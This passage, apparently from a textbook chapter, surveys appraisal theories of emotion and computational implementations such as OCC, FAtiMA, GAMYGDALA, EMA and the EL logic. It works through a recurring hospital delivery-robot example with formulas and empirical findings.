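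| With money as the only value | 0.663 | 0.116 |

The version without inference from choices fit fairly well overall, but it largely failed to predict how people expected one player's feelings to differ from another's in the same situation. The money-only version largely failed to capture people's predictions of envy, guilt, gratitude and respect.

The program learned a pattern for gratitude that is close to OCC's definition. Predicted gratitude rises when a player wins money and when the opponent could have prevented this but chose not to. That resembles joy about an event combined with admiration for the action that led to it. However, the program represents concerns about fairness and reputation as preferences, without OCC's rules or a separate judgement that an action was blameworthy. Its success therefore supports the general idea of appraisal more than OCC's particular list of types.

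The onlookers were not players, and the researchers made up the games. Houlihan and colleagues state that they studied people's intuitive theory of emotion, not its accuracy. They also state that people make systematic errors about others' emotions in some settings. Their results are good evidence for the kind of implicit theory that Ortony and colleagues inferred from readers of novels. Tests on invented characters, such as those in the fables Sarlej and Ryan used, have the same limit.

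Such comparisons between programs and people are fairly new. An earlier model by Ong and colleagues captured predictions of eight emotions in lottery players from the amount won, its difference from the expected amount, and the absolute size of that difference. It gave every player with the same result the same emotions. Houlihan and colleagues reported in 2023 that researchers had not yet compared human judgements with simulations in which agents compute appraisals from their own plans and beliefs.

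### Whether appraisals accompany emotions

In *Associations between cognitive appraisals and emotions* (2024), Yeo and Ong combined the results of 309 studies, covering 47 appraisals and 63 emotions. They examined 853 pairings of an appraisal with an emotion, such as a particular kind of blame with anger. Of the pairings that earlier researchers had predicted, 75% were statistically significant, with an average correlation of .33. Another 420 reports lacked the statistics needed for the analysis.

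Many of these studies used questionnaires about both appraisals and emotions. Yeo and Ong describe one by Tong and Jia (2017), in which participants picked the event that had most engaged their attention in the past fifteen minutes, then rated their appraisals of it and their positive emotions during it.

A correlation of .33 is respectable in psychology, but much looser than a rule in a program. If blame and anger had this correlation and both followed a bell curve, about 61% of people with above-average blame would have above-average anger, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. An OCC program, by contrast, produces anger every time the conditions hold and the potential passes the threshold.

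The fit is loose partly because appraisals are tested one at a time. OCC predicts anger only if Ana both blames someone and is distressed about a related event. Combinations of appraisals predict emotions better. Houlihan and colleagues cite a classifier that used people's ratings on 25 appraisal variables to predict which of fourteen emotion labels they had chosen for real events in their lives. It was right for 51% of 6,000 events, compared with about 7% for random guessing. This is strong evidence that appraisals carry information about emotions, although the classifier was still wrong almost half the time.

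Yeo and Ong also highlight many pairings that nobody had predicted, with an average correlation of .27. Existing lists of appraisals may therefore omit important links. Yeo and Ong offer these pairings as hypotheses for future studies to confirm, and the average may shrink in those studies. None of these figures measures the fit of OCC in particular, because the studies use many different lists of appraisals, including scales by Lazarus and his colleagues and others written for a single study.

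The links between appraisals and emotions also vary between cultures. *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, another chapter of the textbook, describes a 1997 study in which Scherer asked people in six regions of the world to recall times when they had felt each of seven emotions. He asked, for example, how well they could cope with the event and whether their acquaintances would judge the behaviour immoral. The chapter *Positive Emotions* reports that joy was the only emotion with the same pattern across regions on all eight dimensions. OCC can accommodate some of this variation because it does not specify which standards people hold. Two people who disagree about whether queue-jumping is wrong can still both feel reproach when they think someone has done wrong. OCC would have a bigger problem if people in some regions regularly felt reproach without thinking that anyone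 had done wrong.

Critics have also long worried that when the same person reports both the appraisal and the emotion, the reports reflect people's concepts of emotions. Asking participants within fifteen minutes of an event leaves them less time to forget, but their reports could still reflect those concepts.

### Whether appraisals cause emotions

In an experiment on the ward, the nurse could tell a randomly chosen half of the patients with late medicine that a porter had blocked the corridor, and tell the rest that a pipe had burst. If the first half became angrier than the rest, the different explanations would have caused the difference in anger.

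Yeo and Ong's collection includes experiments that manipulate appraisals, such as Halperin (2008), which measured the emotions of 960 participants. Garg and Lerner (2013) did the reverse, manipulating the emotions of 99 participants and measuring their appraisals. Emotions and appraisals may well influence each other, since someone who is already angry may look for a person to blame. A correlation between blame and anger therefore cannot show which came first.

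If participants only read about a late delivery and imagine how they would feel, the experiment may again test their intuitive theory. If their own medicine is late, their anger is real, but the news about the porter might change more than whom they blame, for example by making the delay seem easier to fix. To show that blame makes the difference, the researcher would have to hold the other appraisals constant or at least measure them.

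### The constructionist objection

These tests assume that there is such a thing as anger, which appraisals can accompany or cause. Psychological constructionists doubt that emotion categories are natural kinds, which are groupings, such as gold, that exist in nature whether or not anyone has a word for them. If fear were a natural kind, scientists might hope to find a physical pattern that all cases of fear share. *Misconceptions about Psychological Construction Theories* (2015) contrasts the assumption that fear is a physical type, which may have subtypes, with the constructionist hypothesis that each emotion category contains varied instances. Lindquist's *Emotions Emerge from More Basic Psychological Ingredients* (2013) traces the approach back to James and presents emotions as constructions from more basic psychological parts. She argues that constructionist models arose to explain variability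 in emotion that other approaches could not.

A meta-analysis of measurements of the autonomic nervous system, which controls such things as heart rate and sweating, found no one-to-one mapping between emotion categories and specific patterns of response (Siegel, 2018). This supports the view that anger is a loose collection of different episodes. If it is, a theory that gives exact conditions for anger may describe the word rather than a process in people.

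Clore and Ortony reply that their account is compatible with constructionism. OCC sorts emotions by situation, so Ana can be angry with a racing heart or in cold silence. On this view, we would expect bodily responses to vary, and appraisals are part of the structure of the emotion that people construct. Brosch, who writes about the role of appraisal in this construction, points out that many appraisal theorists agree on some central issues. That is a reason not to make too much of the division between "causal" and "noncausal" theories.

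The reply makes OCC harder to refute. If blame is part of the theory's definition of anger, no experiment can find anger without blame. A weak correlation between blame and what people call anger would then show only that ordinary usage differs from the definition, which Ortony and colleagues already accept. But they intend their proposals to make testable predictions, and some of these do not depend on how anyone defines anger. For example, OCC implies that an unexpected delay will upset Ana more than an equally bad one she saw coming, and an experiment could show that it does not.

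## How do appraisal rules become a working program?

Nobody can implement OCC theory exactly as the book states it. Reisenzein, Hudlicka and colleagues observe in *Computational Modeling of Emotion* that most psychological theories of emotion are too imprecise and incomplete to program directly. Programmers have filled OCC's gaps in different ways, and few have built on each other's work. In *CAAF*, Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues count twelve appraisals that a program would need to cover the whole theory, including intensities. It is unclear what the program should compute for several of them, such as deservingness, proximity and sense of reality.

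### One pass through the cycle

Most of these programs repeat a similar cycle. Suppose the ward robot comes round a corner at 11:40 and finds Ben's bed across the corridor.

| Step | On the ward | What OCC supplies | What the programmer must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive an event | The camera picks up a bed | Nothing | Object recognition, and a decision about what counts as one event |
| Update beliefs | The corridor is impassable, and Ben left the bed there | Nothing | A store of beliefs and a way to infer causes |
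| Compute appraisal variables | The delay hinders the delivery, and the action broke a rule | The list of variables | The robot's goals, standards and tastes, and a way to get numbers from beliefs |
| Match emotion rules | Distress, fear, reproach, anger | The conditions for each type | Exact tests, such as how likely an event must be to count as expected |
| Set intensity | Fear is moderate | The relevant variables and the idea of a threshold | The formula, weights and threshold values |
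| Let it decay | Fear fades | Nothing | A rate of decay, and a rule for combining old and new emotions |
| Express it or act on it | The robot asks Ben to move the bed | Nothing | Links from each emotion to displays and actions |

OCC contributes most in the middle of the cycle. The programs differ most in the third step, because either a person or the software has to rate a bed in a corridor as bad.

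### Where the appraisals come from

In the Affective Reasoner, the program whose intensity variables Elliott and Siegle described, the developer makes that decision in advance by writing frames. These are templates for kinds of situation, with slots for details such as who acted. When an event fits a frame, the program fills the slots and works out the appraisal. Agents with different frames react differently to the same event.

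Elliott later used the program for storytelling. *Lecture 6* (Hoey, 2021) lists the emotion types Elliott added for this purpose, including jealousy, which is resentment over a goal that only one of two agents can reach. An author can change a story by changing a character's goals or standards while leaving the events alone. For example, a boy sitting in a chair is more interesting to an audience if he badly wanted to sit there and knows that he should not, because he then feels both joy and shame.

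FAtiMA also relies on rules that an author writes. Its developers built it in 2005 for FearNot!, an application in which children learn to deal with bullying by role-playing with virtual characters. *FAtiMA Modular* (Dias, Mascarenhas and Paiva, 2014) presented a version divided into modules, so that users could switch off the parts they did not need. *FAtiMA Toolkit* (Mascarenhas, Guimarães and colleagues, 2021) described a version that turned the parts into separate software libraries, so a developer who only wants emotions can use the appraisal library alone.

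An appraisal rule in the toolkit specifies an event, a target, appraisal variables with their values, and the conditions under which the rule applies. In an example from Mascarenhas and colleagues, a rule applies when anyone smiles at the agent, and it sets desirability equal to the agent's rapport with that person. If John smiles at Sam and Sam's rapport with John is 5, the smile has a desirability of 5. That produces joy in proportion, provided it passes Sam's threshold. The toolkit can produce all twenty-two OCC emotion types from just five variables: desirability for oneself, desirability for others, praiseworthiness, goal probability and liking.

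For the ward robot, an author might assign a praiseworthiness of −6 to blocking the corridor, no matter who does it. The robot would then reproach Ben, but also a nurse who had parked a crash trolley there to save someone's life, unless the author had added an exception for emergencies. The appraisal rule doesn't link the −6 to a separate formal statement of the ward's prohibition, so if the hospital changes its policy, someone has to change both.

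FAtiMA characters predict other characters' emotions by running the same appraisal rules again with the beliefs they attribute to the other character. This requires no separate rules for each character, but it assumes that everyone appraises things in the same way. If the robot's rules treat ten minutes' lateness as serious, the robot will expect Ana to be upset about it, even if she would hardly notice.

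GAMYGDALA, described in Popescu, Broekens and van Someren's paper of the same name, requires less of the developer. They designed it for non-player characters, the video game characters that the program controls. The developer gives each character goals, each with a utility from −1 (the character badly wants to avoid it) to 1 (badly wants it). Each relevant event gets a likelihood from 0 to 1, a cause, and a congruence with each goal it affects, from −1 (blocks it completely) to 1 (achieves it). The developer never has to mention emotions. A ghost in Pac-Man might have the goals "get eaten", with a utility of −1, and "catch Pac-Man", with a utility of 0.6. When a powered-up Pac-Man comes close, the ghost has hope and fear at once.

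In exchange for this simplicity, GAMYGDALA covers only the part of OCC that concerns events and goals. It produces sixteen emotion types and leaves out standards and tastes. Its rule for anger therefore requires that another character caused an undesirable event, but not that the character's action was blameworthy. A GAMYGDALA robot would be just as angry with Ben if he had moved the bed to let a resuscitation team through. Popescu and colleagues regard adding norms as a fairly simple extension, and a robot that reasons about obligations would need it.

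In EMA, by Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch, the appraisals come from the agent's own plan. The plan is a network of actions, each with preconditions that must hold beforehand and effects that follow. States of the world have utilities, and future states also have probabilities. In the ward robot's plan, driving down the corridor requires a clear corridor and brings the robot to Ana's bedside, where it must be to hand over the medicine. Ben's bed removes the first precondition, so every later step becomes less likely, including the delivery, which has a high utility of its own. EMA can therefore appraise the bed as undesirable without a rule about beds. It can also search for whoever caused the problem, and for any action the robot could take to undo it. This second search gives the appraisal called controllability.

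The program attaches such appraisals to every relevant proposition in the plan and keeps them up to date. A bad outcome produces fear while it is still uncertain and sadness once it has happened. If another agent caused it and the appraising agent has some control, the result is anger. In Marsella and Gratch's simulation of the actor and the dove, the bird is at first too close for the actor to hit with the umbrella, so control is low and the emotion is fear. When the actor backs away, the bird is within striking distance, control rises, and the fear becomes anger.

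Marsella and Gratch originally based this mapping on OCC. After evaluation studies, they added control to the conditions for anger, so EMA now matches Scherer's account on this point rather than OCC. EMA's rule for anger still does not test whether an action violated a standard, although its assignment of blame can depend on what the agent intended and foresaw.

### A late delivery, with numbers

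GAMYGDALA's published formulas are short enough to work through by hand:

- desirability of an event for a goal = congruence × utility
- likelihood of the goal = (congruence × likelihood of the event + 1) / 2
- intensity = |desirability × change in the goal's likelihood|

The robot's goal, which has a utility of 1, is to get the medicine to Ana by noon. At 11:00 a slightly out-of-date report says the corridor is clear. If that report has a likelihood of 0.6 and a congruence of 1, the likelihood of the goal is (1 × 0.6 + 1) / 2 = 0.8. The goal had no earlier likelihood. In the published examples the program measures the first change from zero, so the change is 0.8 and the robot's hope is 0.8.

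At 11:40 the robot finds the bed. The bed certainly exists, and its congruence with the goal is −0.6. The goal's likelihood therefore falls by 0.6, to (−0.6 + 1) / 2 = 0.2. The event's desirability is −0.6, so the robot's fear has an intensity of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Because Ben caused the problem, the robot also feels anger toward him, with the same intensity.

At 11:50, Ben starts to move the bed, an event with a congruence of 0.6. The likelihood goes back up to 0.8, giving hope at 0.36 and gratitude to Ben at 0.36. But a wheel jams, and noon passes without a delivery. This event has a congruence of −1, so the likelihood falls from 0.8 to 0, and the robot has distress and disappointment, both at 0.8.

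Disappointment depends on that late recovery. GAMYGDALA produces it only when the goal's likelihood falls by more than 0.5 at the moment of failure, a cut-off that Popescu and colleagues call arbitrary. If Ben had never touched the bed, the likelihood would have gone from 0.2 to 0 at noon. The robot would have had distress of 0.2 and no disappointment, although Ana would have been equally badly off. In OCC, unexpectedness is one of several influences on an emotion's strength. GAMYGDALA instead multiplies the whole strength by the change in likelihood, so a disaster the robot has fully foreseen produces almost no distress when it comes.

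The wording of a goal also affects which emotions the program produces. Suppose the designer had written "medicine is late", with a utility of −1, in place of "medicine arrives on time". If Ben never moved the bed, GAMYGDALA would produce fears-confirmed as well as distress at noon, because it defines fears-confirmed only for unwanted goals that come true. Mascarenhas and colleagues avoid this problem in FAtiMA by requiring authors to state every goal as something the agent wants, such as "survive" rather than "don't die".

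Other programs give different emotions for the same morning. The table shows the results of applying the same likelihoods to GAMYGDALA, CAAF, and the FAtiMA Toolkit's published examples of how changes in likelihood map to emotions. CAAF, by Kaptein and colleagues, follows Reisenzein's theory and computes emotions from beliefs and desires alone.

| Time | Likelihood of delivery | GAMYGDALA | FAtiMA Toolkit | CAAF |
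|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | 0.8 | Hope 0.8 | None (starting value) | Hope 0.8, fear 0.2 |
| 11:40 | 0.2 | Fear 0.36 | Disappointment | Hope 0.2, fear 0.8 |
| 11:50 | 0.8 | Hope 0.36 | Relief | Hope 0.8, fear 0.2 |
| 12:00 | 0 | Distress 0.8, disappointment 0.8 | Fears-confirmed, disappointment | Unhappiness 1, disappointment 0.8, surprise 0.8 |

CAAF bases hope and fear on the current odds, while GAMYGDALA bases them on the latest change in those odds. FAtiMA, unlike OCC, treats a large drop in the odds as disappointment even before the outcome is known. If a designer had given the robot a duty to call a nurse whenever its program produced fear about the delivery, that duty would apply at 11:40 in GAMYGDALA and CAAF but not in FAtiMA, even though the facts and the goal were the same. This is another reason to attach duties to appraisals and not to the emotions that a particular program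 derives from them.

GAMYGDALA's likelihood formula also uses only the latest event. If the robot learned at 11:45 that the lift was working, an event with a congruence of 0.1, the chance of delivery would jump from 0.2 to 0.55 even though the bed was still in the way. In one of the published examples, villagers learn that nobody is surrounding their village after all, and the program then sets the chance of the village's destruction to 0.5.

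The published rules are not entirely consistent either. The calculation above follows Popescu and colleagues' verbal definitions, which depend on whether the goal is desirable. Their formal conditions depend on whether the event is desirable and, read literally, would give the robot hope when the bed blocks its way. In the village example, the program produces relief after a change of 0.3, although the formal condition requires more than 0.5. Anyone who builds GAMYGDALA from the article alone has to choose between the versions.

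Pity causes a more serious problem because GAMYGDALA multiplies its intensity by how much the character likes the sufferer. Liking for a stranger starts at zero unless the developer sets another default, so the ward robot would have no pity for a visitor it had never met. Popescu and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. A blacksmith's indifference to a passing traveller may not matter much in a game, but a hospital robot that used pity to decide whom to help would ignore most of the people in need.

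A person made up every congruence in this example. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which situations tend to turn out well, could replace some of those guesses. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for an on-time delivery and nothing otherwise. With no discount for delay, the value it learns for each situation is its estimate of the chance of success. Many such learners update their estimates using a prediction error:

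error = reward now + value of the new situation − value of the old one

At 11:40 the error is 0 + 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, the same as GAMYGDALA's change in likelihood. A robot that had made the trip a thousand times could therefore learn its fear from experience. Kaptein and colleagues describe an earlier OCC program, FLAME, that learns over time how undesirable an event is. But the robot can't learn from a reward for punctual delivery whether Ben did wrong. For that, it would need a separate source of standards, or rewards that already reflected them.

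### Decay

Popescu and colleagues let the developer set the rate of decay. In the village example, fear halves from 0.72 to 0.36 between updates, while in an example from a strategy game it falls only from 0.85 to 0.69. If the ward robot's emotions halve at each update, its fear is 0.36 at 11:40, 0.18 at 11:50 and 0.09 at noon. Its first hope has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2 by 11:50, when Ben's effort adds a new hope of 0.36. GAMYGDALA combines intensities logarithmically, so the result is at least as strong as the strongest part but weaker than the sum. Popescu and colleagues give a logarithmic formula for a character's overall pleasure and arousal, and applying it to the two hopes gives about 0.40.

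By noon that hope has halved to 0.20, even though the delivery can no longer succeed. The villagers, conversely, still have some fear of a siege that they know is not happening. An earlier program called Em let hope and fear fade slowly while the outcome was uncertain and removed them as soon as it was settled. People stay shaken after a danger has passed, as the actors did after the dove had gone. A game designer might therefore prefer the lingering fear, but it could cause trouble in a robot that acts on its fear.

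Decay can also weaken an emotion that should be getting stronger. If nothing changes between 11:40 and noon, the danger to the delivery is just as great and the deadline is closer, which in OCC should strengthen fear. A simple decay rule weakens it. And if the robot's emotions fade with each update instead of each minute, they will fade faster on a busy ward, where updates are more frequent. CAAF ties decay to elapsed time. In one example from Kaptein and colleagues, an intensity i becomes i − i × Δt, where Δt measures the time since the last cycle. The length of the cycle still makes a small difference, since one step of 0.5 leaves 50% of the emotion and two steps of 0.25 leave about 56%.

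Mood usually lasts longer than an emotion. FAtiMA stores it as a number from −10 to 10 that rises with each positive emotion and falls with each negative one. EMA adds up its current appraisals of each type separately and compresses the totals, so an agent can have a fearful mood and a hopeful one at the same time. EMA then adds the mood to new emotions of the same type. If an event gives equal grounds for hope and fear, an agent in a fearful mood will attend to the fear.

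### From emotion to action

Programs differ in how they link emotions to actions. Hoey describes about twenty response channels for each emotion in the Affective Reasoner, ranging from bodily reactions to plans. GAMYGDALA leaves the game to determine how emotions affect actions. In Popescu and colleagues' strategy game, soldiers flee when their fear passes a threshold, and high arousal adds random errors to their choice of route.

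In the FAtiMA Toolkit, each possible action has a priority, which can depend on the agent's mood or emotions. The program multiplies this priority by how certain the agent is of the beliefs behind the action. Suppose an author gives a delivery robot a priority of 8 for calling a nurse to a collapsed visitor and 5 for continuing its delivery. If the robot is only 50% sure that the visitor has collapsed, calling a nurse scores 4 and the robot continues its delivery. That would be a poor decision, since an unnecessary call does little harm and the visitor could die if the robot fails to call. The author would have to set priorities that account for this difference in harm.

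In *If I were you*, Aylett and Louchart gave FAtiMA characters a second round of appraisal, in which a character works out the emotional impact of its possible actions before choosing one. The character then picks the action with the greatest impact, because this makes for better drama. A care robot could use the same method to pick the action that would upset Ana least.

EMA has the most developed account of what follows an emotion. Lazarus's theory included coping, and EMA implements it as a set of procedures that trace an emotion back to whatever produced it. With some of these procedures, the agent acts on the world by making a plan, asking someone for help or making amends. It can also change its own beliefs or goals by deciding that a threat is unlikely (wishful thinking), caring less about the goal (distancing), giving the goal up (resignation) or moving the blame to someone else.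 EMA favors action when the agent has control over the outcome, and otherwise the agent tends to adjust its beliefs or goals. The agent then appraises the new situation, and the cycle repeats.

These strategies can have the same effect on an emotion but affect Ana very differently. Suppose the robot estimates a 0.8 chance that the medicine will be late, and on-time delivery has an importance of 10. If fear is the product of the two, the robot's fear is 8. Finding another route might cut the chance of lateness to 0.3 and the fear to 3. Wishful thinking could also cut the fear to 3 by lowering the believed chance to 0.3, while the real chance stays at 0.8. Distancing might reduce the importance to 4 and the fear to 3.2. A robot that chose whichever strategy reduced its fear with the least effort would have little reason to look for another route.

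Marsella and Gratch wanted to model people, who do all these things. *Computationally Modeling Human Emotion* acknowledges that EMA limits coping too little, because the program can adopt a comforting belief without checking what it implies for related beliefs. The article suggests that designers of intelligent systems might leave out some of the less rational strategies. A robot with obligations would need at least that restriction, because EMA's virtual humans can relieve guilt by changing their beliefs about who was to blame, and a robot that did so would also lose its reason to make amends.

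### What the tests measured

A program can produce emotions that an audience recognises but that differ from those a person would have had. It can also succeed on either measure and still do its job badly. Studies of one of these three outcomes are therefore often weak evidence for the others.

Hoey describes a recognition test of the Affective Reasoner with 141 participants and about 14,000 responses. The participants watched five-second videos of a talking head speaking an ambiguous sentence, such as "I picked up Catapia in Timbuktu", and matched each video to a scenario. In one scenario, Jack is proud of a collector's item. In another, he is gloating because a horse he owns, which his rival could have bought, has won a race. Participants chose correctly for 70% of the computer-generated displays and 53% of those by a human actor.

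The comparison with human acting was unfair. The actors had to imitate OCC's categories after coaching, and someone, it is unclear who, chose the most expressive of eight tapes for the comparison. Hoey suggests letting actors speak the sentence naturally, using their own interpretation, and then pick the description that fits. Even with a better method, the test would show only that viewers can tell pride from gloating in the program's output, not whether Jack would really have gloated.

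EMA's developers have tried to test its accuracy by putting people in situations that change over time, measuring their appraisals, emotions and coping from moment to moment, and comparing these with EMA's predictions. This comes closer to testing a theory of emotion than a recognition test does, because the participants are reacting to events that affect them. Another project modelled how people assign blame, using causation, intention, foreknowledge and coercion, and generated situations in which judgements of blame should differ. Participants' judgements agreed with the model, but the cases were only hypothetical.

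Popescu and colleagues mostly tested GAMYGDALA's speed. It appraised events for 5,000 characters, with five goals and twenty beliefs each, in 0.816 seconds on a single processor thread. They did not test whether the emotions made a game more fun, but they name this as a next step.

There is less evidence that appraisal improves task performance. In Popescu and colleagues' shooting game, wounded characters become aroused and miss more often, which may look lifelike but makes them worse soldiers. In a more useful example from EMA, a visitor to the scene of an accident asks a virtual soldier, "What happened here?" Several things have happened since the accident, including the visitor's own arrival, so a program that picked the latest event would leave out the accident. EMA picks the event that upset the soldier most, so he describes the accident. This shows how emotion could help with a task,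 but not that emotion is necessary, since a program that ranked events by importance might give the same answer. To find out whether appraisal helps the ward robot, someone would have to run it on the same deliveries with and without its emotions and compare how many were late.

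## How can emotions be defined in formal logic?

GAMYGDALA, CAAF and the FAtiMA Toolkit give the ward robot different emotions for the same morning, but we need a worked example to notice. Such differences are easier to find when the condition for each emotion is a formula in a formal logic, because anyone can then prove what follows from it, including things its author never intended. Adam and colleagues wrote such formulas for twenty of OCC's twenty-two emotion types. They left out liking and disliking, which need a richer logic than theirs.

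### Belief, probability, desire and ideals

Their logic, EL, builds emotions mainly from four operators. For the ward robot, these mean:

- Bel(φ): the robot has no doubt that φ is true, though it may be wrong.
- Prob(φ): the robot believes that φ is more probable than not.
- Des(φ): φ is desirable for the robot.
- Idl(φ): ideally φ is true, according to a law, a custom or a moral rule.

Idl is equivalent to the operator O of standard deontic logic, with ideal worlds as the acceptable ones. Des follows the same rules, so an agent's desires never contradict each other. Bel(φ) is true if φ holds in every world that fits the agent's beliefs. Prob is weaker than Bel. A robot can think it probable that the lift is working and probable that the corridor is clear without thinking it probable that both are true. This is correct, since two independent events that each have a 60% chance have only a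 36% chance of both happening.

In OCC, one event can be both desirable and undesirable, such as the death of a friend after a long and painful illness. This conflicts with the ban on contradictory desires. Adam and colleagues avoid the conflict by evaluating an event's consequences instead of the event itself. The loss of the friend is undesirable and the end of his suffering is desirable, but the death itself is neither.

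Std(φ) stands for "the agent accepts φ as a standard", which in EL means that the agent believes Idl(φ). Adam and colleagues acknowledge that people know of many norms they do not accept, but ignore this difference for simplicity. In EL, a robot that knows the ward's rules therefore accepts all of them. EL also has a single Idl for everybody, so if Ana believes that people should be vegetarian and Ben believes that they need not be, one of them is mistaken about what is ideal.

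Finally, two operators describe actions. Happens(a, φ) means that an agent is about to do action a, after which φ will be true. Done(a, φ) means that the agent has just done a, and that φ was true beforehand. All actions are intentional, so if Ben stumbles and knocks a bed across the corridor, EL treats this as an event and not as one of his actions.

### Ben and the bed

The table gives six of the definitions in an equivalent notation.

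| Emotion | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Joy about φ | Bel(φ) ∧ Des(φ) | The agent is sure of something desirable |
| Distress about φ | Bel(φ) ∧ Des(¬φ) | The agent is sure of something undesirable |
| Fear of φ | Prob(φ) ∧ ¬Bel(φ) ∧ Des(¬φ) | The agent thinks something undesirable is probable but not certain |
| Reproach about a and φ | Bel(φ) ∧ Bel(Done(a, Std(¬Happens(a, φ)) ∧ Prob(¬Happens(a, φ)))) | Someone else has just done a, and φ is true. By the agent's standards this should not have happened, and the agent had thought it probably would not |
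| Shame about a and φ | The same as for reproach | The action is the agent's own |
| Anger about a and φ | Reproach about a and φ ∧ distress about φ | The agent reproaches someone for a result that also distresses it |

Hope is the same as fear except that φ is desirable. EL assumes that every agent notices every action as it happens, so suppose the robot watches Ben leave the bed. Call his action "park" and its result "blocked". Four facts are enough for anger:

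1. Before Ben acted, the robot accepted the standard ¬Happens(park, blocked), because the ward forbids blocking the corridor.
2. Before Ben acted, the robot thought that he probably would not block the corridor: Prob(¬Happens(park, blocked)).
3. The robot now believes that Ben has just parked the bed and that the corridor is blocked.
4. The robot wants the corridor clear: Des(¬blocked).

If the robot also remembers the first two facts, the first three together produce reproach. Bel(blocked) and Des(¬blocked) produce distress, and reproach and distress together constitute anger. Without the fourth fact, the robot has reproach but no anger, like the ward manager who watches on a camera.

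In OCC, how surprising an action is affects the strength of reproach, but EL requires the second fact, that the action is surprising, for there to be any reproach at all. Adam and colleagues added this requirement to keep agents from having these emotions too often, since people obey laws without pride and break minor rules without shame. But suppose Ben blocks the corridor every day, so that the robot comes to expect it. An agent cannot think both φ and ¬φ probable, so the second fact is now false, and the robot feels neither reproach nor anger because Ben has broken the rule so often.

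Shame has the same condition. An agent that knows it is about to break a rule does not expect to obey it, so a deliberate wrong with foreseen results produces no shame. If the robot abandons Ana's delivery on purpose, knowing that her medicine will be late, it can be distressed about the delay but cannot feel remorse. One published example is a spy who feels remorse about betraying his country and the damage this caused. Under the formula, he must have thought that his betrayal would probably not cause the damage. Adam and colleagues would have preferred a definition that did not depend on what the agent had in mind when it acted, but found this technically difficult for probability. A designer could delete the condition and let surprise affect only the strength of the emotion, as OCC does, but would also have to add intensities, which EL lacks.

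### Pity and what the other person knows

The robot pities Ana for φ if it believes φ, believes that φ is undesirable for her, and finds it desirable that she not believe φ. The last condition distinguishes pity from gloating, in which the robot finds it desirable that she does believe φ. Adam and colleagues use Ana's belief to represent the event's happening to her. Read literally, though, the formula gives the robot a desire about what Ana believes, which it could satisfy by deceiving her about φ.

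In EL, an agent can pity someone who is not its friend. A person can pity the victims of a distant disaster because he wants people not to suffer undeservedly, and a designer can include this desire as a general assumption. The ward robot can therefore pity a visitor it has never met, which GAMYGDALA's default settings would prevent.

Adam and colleagues also consider a stricter version, in which the agent must think that the other person will probably learn of the event, because they find it odd to be sorry for someone about something she will never know. With it, they can prove that anyone who pities another person expects her to be distressed at some point. But if the collapsed visitor is unconscious and the robot expects her to die without waking, the robot does not pity her under the stricter version. They chose the looser version because it is closer to OCC, and it also suits a hospital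 better.

### What EL proves

One theorem is that an agent with neither desires nor ideals has no emotions. This follows because the formula for every emotion contains a desire, an ideal or both. The theorem fits Lazarus's view that only what matters to a person can cause an emotion.

Strictly speaking, EL does not allow such an agent to exist. Its rules make every logical truth both certain and desirable for everyone, so every agent always has joy that Ana either has her medicine or does not. An agent that has joy about one thing also has joy about everything that follows from it. If the robot has joy that Ana has her medicine, it also has joy that Ana has her medicine or the ward is on fire. Adam and colleagues acknowledge a related oddity, which they accept to keep the logic simple. If marrying Ann and marrying Beth are each desirable, their logic makes it desirable to marry both. The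 theorem is best read as a claim about desires that might go unfulfilled.

Another theorem is that agents always know their own emotions. Fear, for example, consists of Prob(φ), ¬Bel(φ) and Des(¬φ). EL assumes that agents are aware of what they find probable, what they doubt and what they want, so a frightened agent believes each of the three parts and therefore believes that it has fear. The same reasoning applies when an emotion is absent. In EL, then, no agent is angry without realising it or mistakes resentment for reproach, but it is hard to believe that the same is true of people. This self-knowledge would be useful in a robot that has to report its own states, but the designer would have to build it in, because the theorem depends on EL's assumption that agents are perfectly aware of their own beliefs and desires.

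Some theorems link emotions over time. For example, the robot might hope that Ben won't block the corridor, and have a standard that he would violate by blocking it. One can then prove in advance that the robot will reproach Ben if he blocks the corridor and the robot believes it is blocked. An agent could use such theorems to predict how its own actions will affect others.

EL is less strict about relief and satisfaction. In the version of the ward case that ends well, the robot expected success at 11:00 and lateness at 11:40, and it reached Ana at 11:58. In EL, the robot then has both satisfaction and relief about the delivery. Adam and colleagues think the two should exclude each other, and suggest a tighter definition of relief that depends on which expectation came last. The looser definition seems better here because the robot has grounds for both emotions, having hoped for the delivery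 and later feared that it would fail.

They also claim that the consistency of EL shows that OCC is free of contradictions. This claim is too strong because each emotion's name in EL abbreviates a longer formula, and adding abbreviations to a consistent logic can never make it inconsistent. A contradiction in the book could have disappeared when they chose how to translate it.

### Small risks and mixed feelings

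Fear requires Prob(φ), so an agent cannot fear anything it considers less likely than not. If the robot estimates a 10% chance that a pale, unsteady visitor is about to collapse, it does not fear for her, however bad a collapse would be. People fear much smaller risks than this, and nurses need to in order to do their job well.

The formal definition of Prob is slightly looser than its informal reading. It requires only that any two sets of worlds counted as probable share at least one world. A designer could therefore count the collapse as probable at 10%. But "she will not collapse" would then not count as probable, even at 90%, which would make everything else the robot infers from probabilities unreliable.

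Hope that the medicine arrives on time requires Prob(on time), and fear that it does not requires Prob(¬on time). Adam and colleagues prove that no agent has both emotions at once, because these conditions cannot both be true. The robot therefore has only hope at 11:00, when its chance of success is 80%, and only fear at 11:40, when the chance is 20%. At exactly 50% it has neither emotion, although one might expect anxiety to be greatest at that point.

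This theorem conflicts with the book it formalises. Ortony, Clore and Collins discuss people who hope for an event and fear that it will not happen, and suggest that the strengths of the two emotions should add up to a constant. Steunebrink and colleagues allow this combination in their own logic of OCC, where an agent can hope that a plan will achieve a goal and also fear that it will not. They then derive the conditions under which the sum is constant. Suppose on-time delivery has a desirability of 1 and every weight is 1. At a likelihood of 0.8, the potential for hope is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 and the potential for fear is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. At a likelihood of 0.2, the two values swap, and the total is 3 in both cases.

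The potentials add up correctly, but the intensities do so only if we assume that the threshold for hope is the exact negative of the threshold for fear. Unless both thresholds are zero, one must then be negative, and that emotion's intensity will exceed its potential. Steunebrink and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable if thresholds depend on mood, but it is still an odd requirement, and nothing in the book's informal remark suggests it.

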